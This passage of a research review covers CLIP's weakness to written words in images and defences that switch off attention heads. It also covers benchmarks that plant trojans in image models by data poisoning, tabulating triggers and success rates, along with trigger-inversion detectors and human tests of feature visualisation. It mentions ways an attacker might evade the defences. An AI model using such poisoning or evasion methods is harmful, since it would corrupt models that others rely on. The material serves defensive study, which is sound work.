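Hufe and colleagues also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model that adapts ViT-L to classify photographs of skin lesions. Adding the name of a wrong diagnosis to the images lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.10% to 62.10%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.40%. On another dataset, where the model separates benign from malignant lesions, the attack lowered accuracy from 77.80% to 55.19%, and the edit raised it to 70.92%. Without an attack, the edited model was slightly less accurate than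 the original on one of four datasets and more accurate on the other three. An attacker would need a way to put words into a medical image, so accidental text may be the more common danger. X-rays, for example, often carry letters such as "R" to mark a side of the body.

### Suppressing sparse features that respond to writing

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed sparse features instead of heads. They trained autoencoders on the activations of every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. In the dataset examples they show, the images that most strongly activate the model's own neurons mix several subjects, while some sparse features respond mainly to pictures with writing on them.

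A feature that responds to writing is useful for a repair only if changing it changes the output. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities over a vocabulary of words changed. Their steerability measure is roughly $1/n$ when the change is spread evenly over $n$ words. At their threshold of 0.10, a feature counts as steerable if it pushes the output towards about ten words or fewer. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. In a sample of a quarter of that layer's neurons and features, steering neurons could promote about 50 of 5,000 words, and steering features about 550. The measure ignores meaning, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can still score well.

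Joseph and colleagues report that suppressing selected features gave the best defence against typographic attacks at the time, with the strongest effects in the middle layers. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the results as only comparable to those of Defense-Prefix. They relied on published figures and did not test Joseph and colleagues' method themselves because of problems with the availability of its code.

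### Random directions in place of a trained dictionary

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures and thousands of trial classifications. Its search took about six and a half hours for ViT-L on the full training set, although a much smaller sample gave nearly the same heads. Two methods from a group at the University of Virginia avoid most of this. The first, in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), also corrects a weakness of the attention score, which is that a head can attend to text without passing on any information about it.

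For one head, let $A_j$ be its attention to patch $j$ and $v_j$ the information it would take from that patch. Pick a direction $u$ in the head's output and let $V_j = \langle v_j, u\rangle$ be how much of that direction the patch supplies. The head's total output along $u$ is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. If $s_j$ is the raw attention value before normalisation, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

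This value is large when the head attends to the patch and the patch supplies more of the direction than the weighted average does. The researchers keep only the positive values, average them separately over patches with and without added text, and divide the text average by the sum of both averages. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the direction comes almost entirely from writing.

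A sparse autoencoder would be the usual source of meaningful directions, but here the researchers draw them at random, 16 for every dimension of the head. They argue that with enough draws at least one will line up with a concept. If a single draw succeeds with probability $p$, then success with probability $P$ requires

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

draws. With an invented $p$ of 0.005 and $P$ of 0.99, that makes 919. A head has far fewer dimensions than the whole layer, which makes a lucky draw more likely. The argument fits the method only loosely, however, because the score of a head is the average over all its random directions and not the score of the lucky one.

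The search needs 1,280 pictures with words added at known positions, but no class labels. It took 14 seconds for ViT-L. By default, the method searches only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. It then moves all of each selected head's attention from the patches to the class token. Accuracy rose by 7.7 to 36.1 points across five models and four sets of attacked pictures. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 0.54 points on average, the same as the loss computed from Dyslexify's published figures.

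Varying the threshold shows how concentrated the weakness is. In ViT-H, the default threshold selected 15 heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. A stricter threshold selected only four heads and still raised accuracy to 66.5%, with no loss on clean pictures. So four heads account for more than half of the gain, and the other 11 account for the rest.

### Dataset examples as the instrument

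The second method from the Virginia group comes nearest to what OpenAI had hoped for in 2021, because it selects heads by looking at the images that activate their features. Liu and colleagues trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which every attention head has its own encoder, so that each sparse feature belongs to exactly one head. They then collected the images that activate a feature most and computed how alike these are:

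$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is CLIP's embedding of the $i$-th of the $N$ images that activate feature $c$. This clarity score is high for a feature whose images all show mallards and low for one whose images have only writing in common, such as a product label, a book cover, a watermark and an engraved plaque. A head's score is the average over its features, and the method switches off heads that score more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. The method doesn't require labels or pictures with added words.

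A low clarity score doesn't necessarily mean that a head responds to writing. The images for a polysemantic feature would also have little in common, as might those for a feature that responds to a colour. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the clarity score with the text-attribution score from the training-free method. The two agreed in all 29 blocks in the last fifth of the five models, which suggests that low clarity usually does go with text in those layers. An auditor who had not thought of writing would still have to look at the images to learn what the low-scoring heads have in common.

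The table gives their comparison as percentage accuracy, averaged over five OpenCLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The last column is for ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image editor had added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and similar text.

| Method | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Sticky notes from 2022 | Text added by image editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
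| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Heads chosen by clarity, with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

These are the developers' own measurements, and Dyslexify's published figures are higher, at 68.5% on RTA-100 and 70.7% on the sticky notes. The clarity method still scores higher on both. Its abstract gives an accuracy loss of up to 1% on clean pictures, but that is the average over the models. In ViT-bigG/14 the loss was 3.3 points, which the gate in the last row reduces to 0.4. The gate switches a head off for a picture only if the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

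Two controls make the result more convincing. Liu and colleagues first switched off twenty random sets of heads, each the same size as the chosen set. On average, the random sets lowered accuracy on attacked pictures in three of the five models. The chosen heads beat the best random set in all five, though only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. They also tested whether the trained dictionary was necessary. Ranking heads directly from gradients worked about as well as using the dictionary, but it needed pictures with added text. The dictionary is therefore useful mainly when the researcher wants to choose heads from unlabelled, unaltered pictures.

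Liu and colleagues also tested how written words in the image collection affect their ranking of heads by clarity. They compared the ranking with the accuracy recovered by switching off each head alone, using a rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). On clean images the correlation was 0.611 for ViT-B/16 and 0.280 for ViT-H/14. When they added words from a set of only five to the images, it fell to 0.166 and 0.000. CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, so a feature that responds to writing now seemed to have a clear visual subject. When the team instead measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, an image model trained without language, the correlations were 0.592 and 0.284.

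### Little effect in models that answer in text

*Dyslexify* warns that its defence may be of limited use in generative vision-language models, because they usually receive information from all the patches and not just from a class token. The Virginia group tried a blunter edit that sets the whole output of the selected heads to zero, and tested it on Waseda and colleagues' benchmark of ordinary scenes with one misleading word.

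The training-free method raised accuracy, averaged over the three difficulty levels, by at most 1.73 points (from 44.35% to 46.07%, in the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models tested). Liu and colleagues call the gains "substantial" in their abstract. Qwen3-VL models gained 0.97 to 1.58 points, and InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. The label-free method produced similar gains. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, switching off the same number of random heads worked as well on the easy and medium questions. Only on the hard questions did the chosen heads do better, with 28 more right answers out of 3,166. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their choice of heads is better than a random one in such models.

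Either these models process written words through many more pathways, or much of the error arises after the image encoder, in the language model. Neither study shows which explanation is correct. The repair that works for CLIP as a classifier leaves the larger systems built on such encoders almost as vulnerable as before.

### The cost in reading

Removing a model's response to writing makes it worse at tasks that depend on reading text. Hufe and colleagues measured this on a benchmark of single words cropped from images, where the model has to choose the right word from a list. With the shorter list, accuracy fell from about 66% to 35.5% for ViT-L and from about 75% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. Across all models and both list lengths, it fell by 8 to 30 points. They conclude that the edited models are unsuitable for applications that need text recognition, and offer them for uses where misleading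 text is the greater risk.

The label-free gate preserves accuracy on pictures without text, but it does not solve this problem because it switches the heads off when there is text to read. Liu and colleagues leave measuring the lost reading ability to future work, and the training-free study does not measure it either. That is a significant gap, because people use generative models to read signs, forms and screenshots, and Waseda and colleagues designed their benchmark to test text recognition as well as resistance to attack. Blurring also impairs reading, but a developer can turn it off for tasks that need reading without keeping two versions of the model.

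### Attackers who know about the defence

Security researchers usually test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and tries to get round it. Neither of the two teams that switch off heads did so. Hufe and colleagues say such a test is not feasible because typographic attacks are non-differentiable, meaning an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one written word to a better one. This is a weak reason, because Goh and colleagues found most of their attack words without a gradient, by trying class names. An attacker could do the same with words, sizes, fonts and positions against the edited model.

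After the training-free repair, ViT-L still predicted the written word instead of the object in 21.2% of the RTA-100 pictures and 31.1% of the sticky-note photographs, even though nobody had chosen the words to defeat the repair. An attacker who could try several words on the same object would presumably succeed more often.

Liu and colleagues found that pictures with scrambled letters give almost the same ranking of heads as pictures with real words, so changing the wording or the font would probably not be enough to evade the defence. They think extreme warping, handwriting or very low contrast could plausibly get round it, as could attacks aimed at the heads with middling scores, which the method leaves on. Faint writing might also get past the gate by influencing the answer without pushing any one head's output above its threshold. All these defences deal only with writing, and do nothing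 specific against the computer-optimised patches that researchers have used on robot-control models.

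## A test with planted faults: the 2023 trojan benchmark

Goh and colleagues found several faults in CLIP by inspecting its neurons, but nobody knows how many they missed, because real models don't come with a list of their faults. To estimate what share of faults a technique reveals, researchers have to plant some in a model and check which ones the technique finds. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, call this "counterauditing".

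In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested tools, including four kinds of feature visualisation, with 1,000 human participants. The network has no text encoder, so the scores are not direct evidence about multimodal models.

### Twelve trojans

Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by data poisoning. They gave a small share of the ImageNet pictures wrong labels, each paired with a particular trigger, and then trained an existing ResNet-50 for two more passes over the dataset. They picked the wrong classes at random and chose triggers that anyone would recognise. The last column shows how often each trojan worked on pictures outside the training set.

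| Kind of trigger | Trigger and resulting class | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92.0–98.0 |
| Style | jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82.0–100 |
| Natural object | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 30.8–42.8 |

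For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small image at a random place in one of every 3,000 pictures and blurred its edges so that the network could not just learn to look for sharp edges. For a style trojan, a program repainted the same share of pictures in the texture of a reference image. For the natural-object trojans, the researchers relabelled about one picture in 1,500, using pictures that already contained the object and leaving the images unchanged. These trojans are probably the most realistic, because a network can learn to link forks with cicadas the same way it learns to link forks with food.

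Four of the triggers work only on one class of picture. The green star, for example, turns wallets into orangutans but should not affect anything else. To teach this, the researchers also added the star to pictures of other things and left their labels alone. After all this training, the network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Nine ways to draw a trigger

Each method received a trojan's target class and had to produce images that reveal the trigger. This helps considerably, since an auditor of a real model would have to examine all 1,000 classes. The researchers made 100 images per method and trojan and kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

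The four kinds of feature visualisation differ in how they represent the image during optimisation and which neurons they visualise. Two use a Fourier parameterisation, which builds the image from waves and adjusts their strengths. The other two use a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Within each pair, one visualises the output neuron of the target class and the other visualises neurons in the layer below it.

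To pick those inner neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled each neuron's activation in turn on validation images and kept the ten that raised the target class's score most. A ResNet-50 computes its class scores linearly from that layer, so the rule selects neurons with a large $w_{c,k}\,\bar{a}_k$, where $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of neuron $k$ for class $c$ and $\bar{a}_k$ is its average activation on the validation images. A neuron that fires only for smiley emojis has an average near zero on images without emojis, so the rule would not select it.

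The other existing methods come from research on attacks. One is the adversarial patch, the optimised sticker to which Goh and colleagues compared their typographic attacks. TABOR, a method for recovering trojan triggers, adds penalties on the patch's size and shape. Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator to make the patch, which gives it more recognisable content. Casper and colleagues added two new methods. One retrains the generator to produce a range of patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real images for the ones whose representations in the network are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, then tests which of these images fool the network best.

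### What the participants recognised

Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 participants, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine together. For each trojan, a participant looked at the method's ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The researchers made the choice moderately difficult by using wrong options that were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

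Casper, Yun and colleagues reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that the best of the nine methods helped people find the right trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. The combined images did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

No method worked for the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those, an average of 49% correct over all twelve trojans would mean about 67% on the other eight. The elephant-skin trojan made the network answer "ice cream" every time, yet none of the nine methods revealed it reliably, so a fault can be consistent and still very hard to find.

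The usefulness of feature visualisation depended on how the image was parameterised. With a CPPN, visualisations of the output neuron were among the four most useful methods, alongside both versions of the feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE. With the Fourier parameterisation, neither the output neuron nor the inner neurons gave convincing results. The network and the trojans were the same, so the parameterisation alone could determine whether people saw the trigger, and an auditor of a real model would not know which one to trust.

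Inner neurons were less useful than the output neuron, which matters for OpenAI's argument from CLIP because that also concerns inner neurons. Casper and colleagues think that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that images of single neurons mostly show features that have little to do with the trigger. The selection rule may also have contributed, as may the software, since some optimisation runs for inner neurons failed and gave only grey images.

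Casper and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Participants who have to choose may pick the right answer because a useless image happens to look slightly more like it than like the others. They suspect this happened with TABOR, whose images were close to noise. There were only twelve trojans, and the results may depend on the survey's wording and options. Planted trojans also tend to be very strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They also doubt that a poor result here is strong evidence against a tool. When they gave the survey to CLIP, it did worse than people.

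### Triggers that the dataset does not contain

If no picture in the auditor's collection contains the smiley emoji, the dataset examples for the bullfrog output neuron will show bullfrogs and things that resemble them, however strongly the emoji would activate the neuron. Adding pictures helps only if one of them contains the trigger, and an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs. Feature visualisation searches all possible images, so it can in principle find a trigger that appears in no existing picture.

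The optimised image may show something other than the trojan that also activates the neuron. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered the later competition with a form of feature visualisation, found that maximising a class neuron tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and obscure the trojan. Methods that paste a patch into other pictures can penalise patches that resemble the target class, which may explain part of their advantage.

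The argument about missing triggers applies to patches and styles, but less to natural objects. Ordinary collections contain forks, so the dataset examples for the cicada neuron might well show some. The argument is also weaker if the auditor has the training data. If one picture in 3,000 is poisoned, ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures include over 400 poisoned ones, and an auditor who searched the training set might notice the emojis.

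The benchmark doesn't compare feature visualisation with dataset examples, because Casper and colleagues did not include the latter among the nine methods. SNAFUE is the closest to dataset examples because it shows real images. Like them, it cannot find anything missing from its collection, which has about 265,000 images. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its top ten in only two of four cases.

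The researchers got a similar result when they tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. They ran the methods on pictures containing the patch triggers and compared the marked area with the patch's true position. Only one method, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the answer changes, consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

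*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on models with planted shortcuts instead of trojans. One kind ranks training pictures by their importance for an answer, which is similar to looking at dataset examples. All three were ineffective when the user did not know what shortcut to look for, especially if it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable result for some explanation methods, so the question was not settled.

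SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. In a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, it found that pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle makes the network classify it as a tricycle, presumably because children appear with tricycles in the training pictures. Casper and colleagues confirmed such findings by pasting the images into other pictures and recording the network's classifications. Testing outputs could also have found this error, but only if someone had thought to try adding a child.

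### Whether a faulty model looks different

The year before, Denain and Steinhardt had asked the easier question of whether visualisations of a faulty model differ at all from those of a normal one. They compared 24 ResNet-50 models that had various faults with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in the random numbers used in training. They did not use human participants.

One of their five methods is a kind of feature visualisation called a caricature. Instead of activating one neuron, it optimises an image to reproduce a layer's whole pattern of activation on a given picture, which shows roughly what the layer takes from it. Let $z$ be the caricature from the suspect model, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those from the normal models for the same picture, and $d$ a measure of visual difference. The anomaly score is

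$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

In a made-up example, if the suspect model's caricature differs from the normal models' caricatures by 0.6 on average, and the normal ones differ from each other by 0.5, the score is 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 pictures and seven layers and counted a model as detected if it scored higher than every normal model. The table also includes integrated gradients, an attribution method.

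| Fault | Models | Detected by caricatures | Detected by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different training, mostly with a clear loss of accuracy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trojan | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Class number printed on some or all training pictures | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All training pictures of one class removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary accuracy test would reveal most of the ten models in the first row, but the trojans lowered accuracy on normal pictures by at most one percentage point. The caricatures of all six trojaned models still stood out, even though the 50 pictures did not contain the triggers. This supports the idea that synthesis can detect a trojan without examples of its trigger, but the caricatures only show that something is wrong, not what the trigger is. Half of these trojans also came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training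 pictures, far more than the one in 3,000 that Casper and colleagues used for a patch.

The models trained without images of backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels got every picture of the missing class wrong, but their caricatures looked normal. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that classes share most of their features, so leaving one out hardly changes what the network learns. A group of people missing from the training data might be equally hard to detect from caricatures, although they did not test that.

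Another test used ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance, to measure whether the score was higher on the pictures that a faulty model mishandles, such as those with a trigger. For trojans, caricatures of most layers scored near chance, and only the deepest layer did much better, at 69% to 93%. All four attribution methods scored at least 94%. No method could pick out the abnormal pictures for every kind of fault.

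Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the tests easy, so failing them is more informative than passing them. For example, an auditor rarely has a dozen normal copies to compare with the model under examination.

### The 2024 competition

The 2024 competition used the same classifier. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with new images or captions, and to name the triggers of four more natural-object trojans that the organisers kept secret until the end. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the generator method. The organisers concluded that, across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods could help people find all the patch and natural-object triggers. People still could not find the style triggers, and the organisers did not know whether the methods were too weak or the triggers were too hard for lay participants to interpret.

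The table shows the guesses for the secret triggers, which had success rates of only 18% to 40%:

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation (feature visualisation) | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD (patch, caption and image generator) | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
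| TextCAVs (words only) | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's method, did well to find three of the four triggers. It optimises the image with few constraints and rewards variety. But the two methods that found all four also used a clean network for comparison. RFLA-Gen2 looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses and a clean one does not. TextCAVs produces no images. It learns a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's activations, uses the map to turn each word into a direction in those activations, and measures how sensitive the class score is to that direction. It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is than a clean ImageNet model. According to *TextCAVs* (2024), once the map exists, the user needs only the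 words to be tested. This makes new suspicions quick to test, but the method cannot find a trigger that is missing from the word list.

An auditor who receives a finished model often has no clean version for comparison, or only has the version from before further training. In the second case, these methods might help the auditor check what the further training added.

### Planted faults in CLIP-type and generative models

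Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 test, in which people judged the images, on a CLIP-type or generative vision-language model. Researchers have planted trojans in such models, but mostly to test automatic detectors. These detectors commonly use trigger inversion, which optimises a change to the input until it has the effect of a trigger. The method resembles feature visualisation, but its result does not have to make sense to a person.

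Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, consider a company that hires an outside firm to adapt CLIP to its own classes. The firm trains a small added network that adjusts the text prompts for each image, and a dishonest firm can hide a trojan in it. CLIP's encoders stay unchanged, so visualising their neurons would reveal nothing. For each class $c$, the method looks for one faint change $\delta$ that moves many unrelated pictures $D$ into that class:

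$$\delta_c = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 4/255}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Bigl[\ell_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \ne c}\ell_{c'}(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class $c$, and the limit lets each colour value change by at most 4 out of 255. The method needs 1,000 unlabelled pictures but no example of the trigger. A class stands out if the search succeeds unusually easily and the result works unusually well on new pictures.

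Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, 40 of which contained trojans. It classified 47 correctly, finding 38 of the 40 trojaned models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would have been right 40 times. Neural Cleanse, the predecessor of TABOR, did no better than chance on the same models.

Jindal and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to repair the adapted models, by adding them to correctly labelled pictures and training the models a little further. The trojans' average success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 81%. The method still worked against an attacker who knew about it and trained the trojan to respond only to the exact trigger. But the recovered changes are nearly invisible, so they don't show people what the trigger looks like. Jindal and colleagues did not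 test triggers such as a fork or a chair, the kind that people had to recognise in the 2023 test.

Inversion is harder when the target is not a class. *InverTune* (2025) explains that a trojan in CLIP links a visual trigger to a text, so methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports detecting trojaned CLIP models with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 89%, but it did less well on SigLIP. It also rendered the recovered triggers with an image generator, and the pictures showed the same subject as those made from the real triggers. This is close to feature visualisation, but it was not tested on people.

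Descriptions of CLIP's attention heads seem to help only once the trigger is known. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the descriptions of some late heads in a trojaned model changed completely when the input contained the trigger, but the researchers had to supply that input themselves.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) provides a standard set of planted trojans for generative models, but its purpose is to compare attacks. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector on BLIP, a model that matches images with texts and writes captions. Using the model's internal activations, the detector flagged 92.4% of inputs with a hidden trigger, but also 9.9% of clean inputs. It identified the word with the trigger in 94% of cases. Because it examines inputs one at a time, it can detect a trojan only when an input contains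 the trigger.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about repair than the CLIP-Inspector results suggest. It describes a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful detection method, but removing a trojan completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. The programme also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that arise without an attacker but could be exploited in the same way. Methods that work on planted trojans may not work on these. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about language models, where the measured benefit of interpretability tools can vary greatly with how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model.

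The 2023 classifier has one output neuron per class, so an auditor can at least check every class. CLIP has no fixed classes until a user supplies labels, and a generative model can answer with any text. Reese and colleagues consider the usual detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs. A generative vision-language model also takes text inputs, along with images.

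## Whether a neuron's pictures show what the neuron does

In the trojan benchmark, people looked for a planted trigger in synthetic pictures. A more basic test is whether someone who has seen a neuron's pictures can predict how it will respond to a new photograph. The argument for auditing models from the inside depends on people being able to do this, because its second claim is that the pictures show what a unit does on the inputs the model receives in use. If that claim is false, an auditor may mistake a harmful unit for a harmless one, or the reverse.

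### Choosing the photograph that a unit prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues had people predict the activations of channels inside Inception V1. Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, is an older image classifier and, like a ResNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Most of the well-known work on feature visualisation used the same network, so the choice of network favoured the method.

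In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that activate a channel very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Either all 18 were synthetic or all were photographs from ImageNet. Two new photographs appeared between the two sets, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one with the strong activation, which guessing would get right half the time.

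The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with natural ones, and close to chance with no pictures. With natural pictures they answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more often sure of their answer. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic pictures and 91% with natural ones. Only the synthetic figure changed much between experiments, so the benefit of synthetic pictures may depend more on who looks at them and which channels they see than the benefit of natural ones does.

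Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and they tested several possible explanations for the synthetic pictures' weaker results. People who knew CNNs did no better than lay people. Channels that earlier researchers had selected as especially easy to interpret gave slightly higher scores than random ones, but the difference was not significant. Articles often print a single picture for each unit, and when participants saw only one strongly activating picture and no weak ones, they scored 64% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

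One objection is that the test favoured photographs as explanations, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images. That seems right for social biases and shortcuts, but it is less convincing for adversarial weaknesses. A computer-optimised sticker is not a natural image, and an experiment that tests people on photographs cannot show whether synthetic pictures would help them predict the sticker's effect.

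The experimenters also made the task as easy as they could by taking all the photographs from the extremes of a channel's range. The 82% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an auditor could expect in practice.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation argue that an optimised image should contain only the part that drives a neuron's activation, whereas a photograph of a dog shows the eyes and the rest of the face together.

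Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a greyish square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different spot. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

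The study used 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five groups for the main experiment. Four groups saw different reference pictures: synthetic ones, natural ones, a mixture of five natural and four synthetic, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. The fifth group saw no reference pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in this study and the earlier experiments.

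| Task | Synthetic pictures | Natural pictures | No pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the preferred photograph, first experiment | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| The same, second experiment | 72 | 91 | not reported here |
| The same, with one reference picture | 64 | 73 | not reported here |
| Choose the less harmful covering | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

Synthetic pictures and photographs helped people equally in this task, and each kind of picture raised scores by only six or seven points over having none. People can do fairly well without pictures because some guesses are sensible for almost any channel. Always keeping the main object visible scored 63%, and so did choosing the square that covers the plainer patch of the image. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, answered all the trials and beat the crowd workers by only one to six points, so lack of effort or training does not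 explain the low scores.

Accuracy varied widely between channels. Participants did clearly worse than chance on one channel and were right most of the time on a few. They also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The experiment used squares of only one size, which cannot isolate a small cause such as an eye very precisely. Still, synthetic pictures did not show their supposed advantage in this task, where it should have appeared.

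### Human studies of CLIP

Inception V1 only processes images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-choice task on nine models, including two CLIP models. They randomly chose 84 units from each model, and at least 63 crowd workers per model passed the quality checks.

With natural pictures, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than Inception V1. Synthetic pictures helped less than natural ones for every model tested with both. The researchers found no generally accepted way to make synthetic pictures for vision transformers, and they rejected one published method because they could not justify one of its steps. For CLIP, they therefore compared the two kinds of picture only on the ResNet version.

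In most models, a unit's depth in the network barely predicted how well people understood it. In the two CLIP models, however, later layers were clearly easier to understand than earlier ones. The 76% of neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable came from the last convolutional layer, so that figure probably overstates the share for the whole network.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same reference pictures, but participants now chose between photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. In a collection the size of ImageNet's training set, about 12,800 pictures activate a unit more strongly than an image at that percentile does, and the nine reference pictures come from the top of these.

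This small change reduced accuracy with synthetic pictures almost to chance. Accuracy with natural pictures also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the best understood in the harder ones.

If a unit does one thing at its peak activation and something else below it, the harder task is the relevant one for an auditor, though one might call it unfair. The researchers looked for such a break and found none, because the number of images tapers off smoothly as activation rises, with no separate group at the top. But a smooth curve does not rule out a change of meaning, as the Africa neuron in CLIP shows.

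Judging every unit this way would also be expensive. The researchers estimated that testing all of Inception V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 US dollars. Newer models have many more units.

The scores in these studies may also be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could find the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating pictures all show ears of corn, the photograph without corn is more likely to be right, whatever the unit detects. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with pictures from the exact middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

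ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 on the two-choice task, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline, by about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. So part of the accuracy in the earlier studies comes from seeing what does not activate a unit, and raw scores are not a fair way to compare models. Borowski and colleagues' single-picture result avoids this problem because those participants saw no weakly activating pictures.

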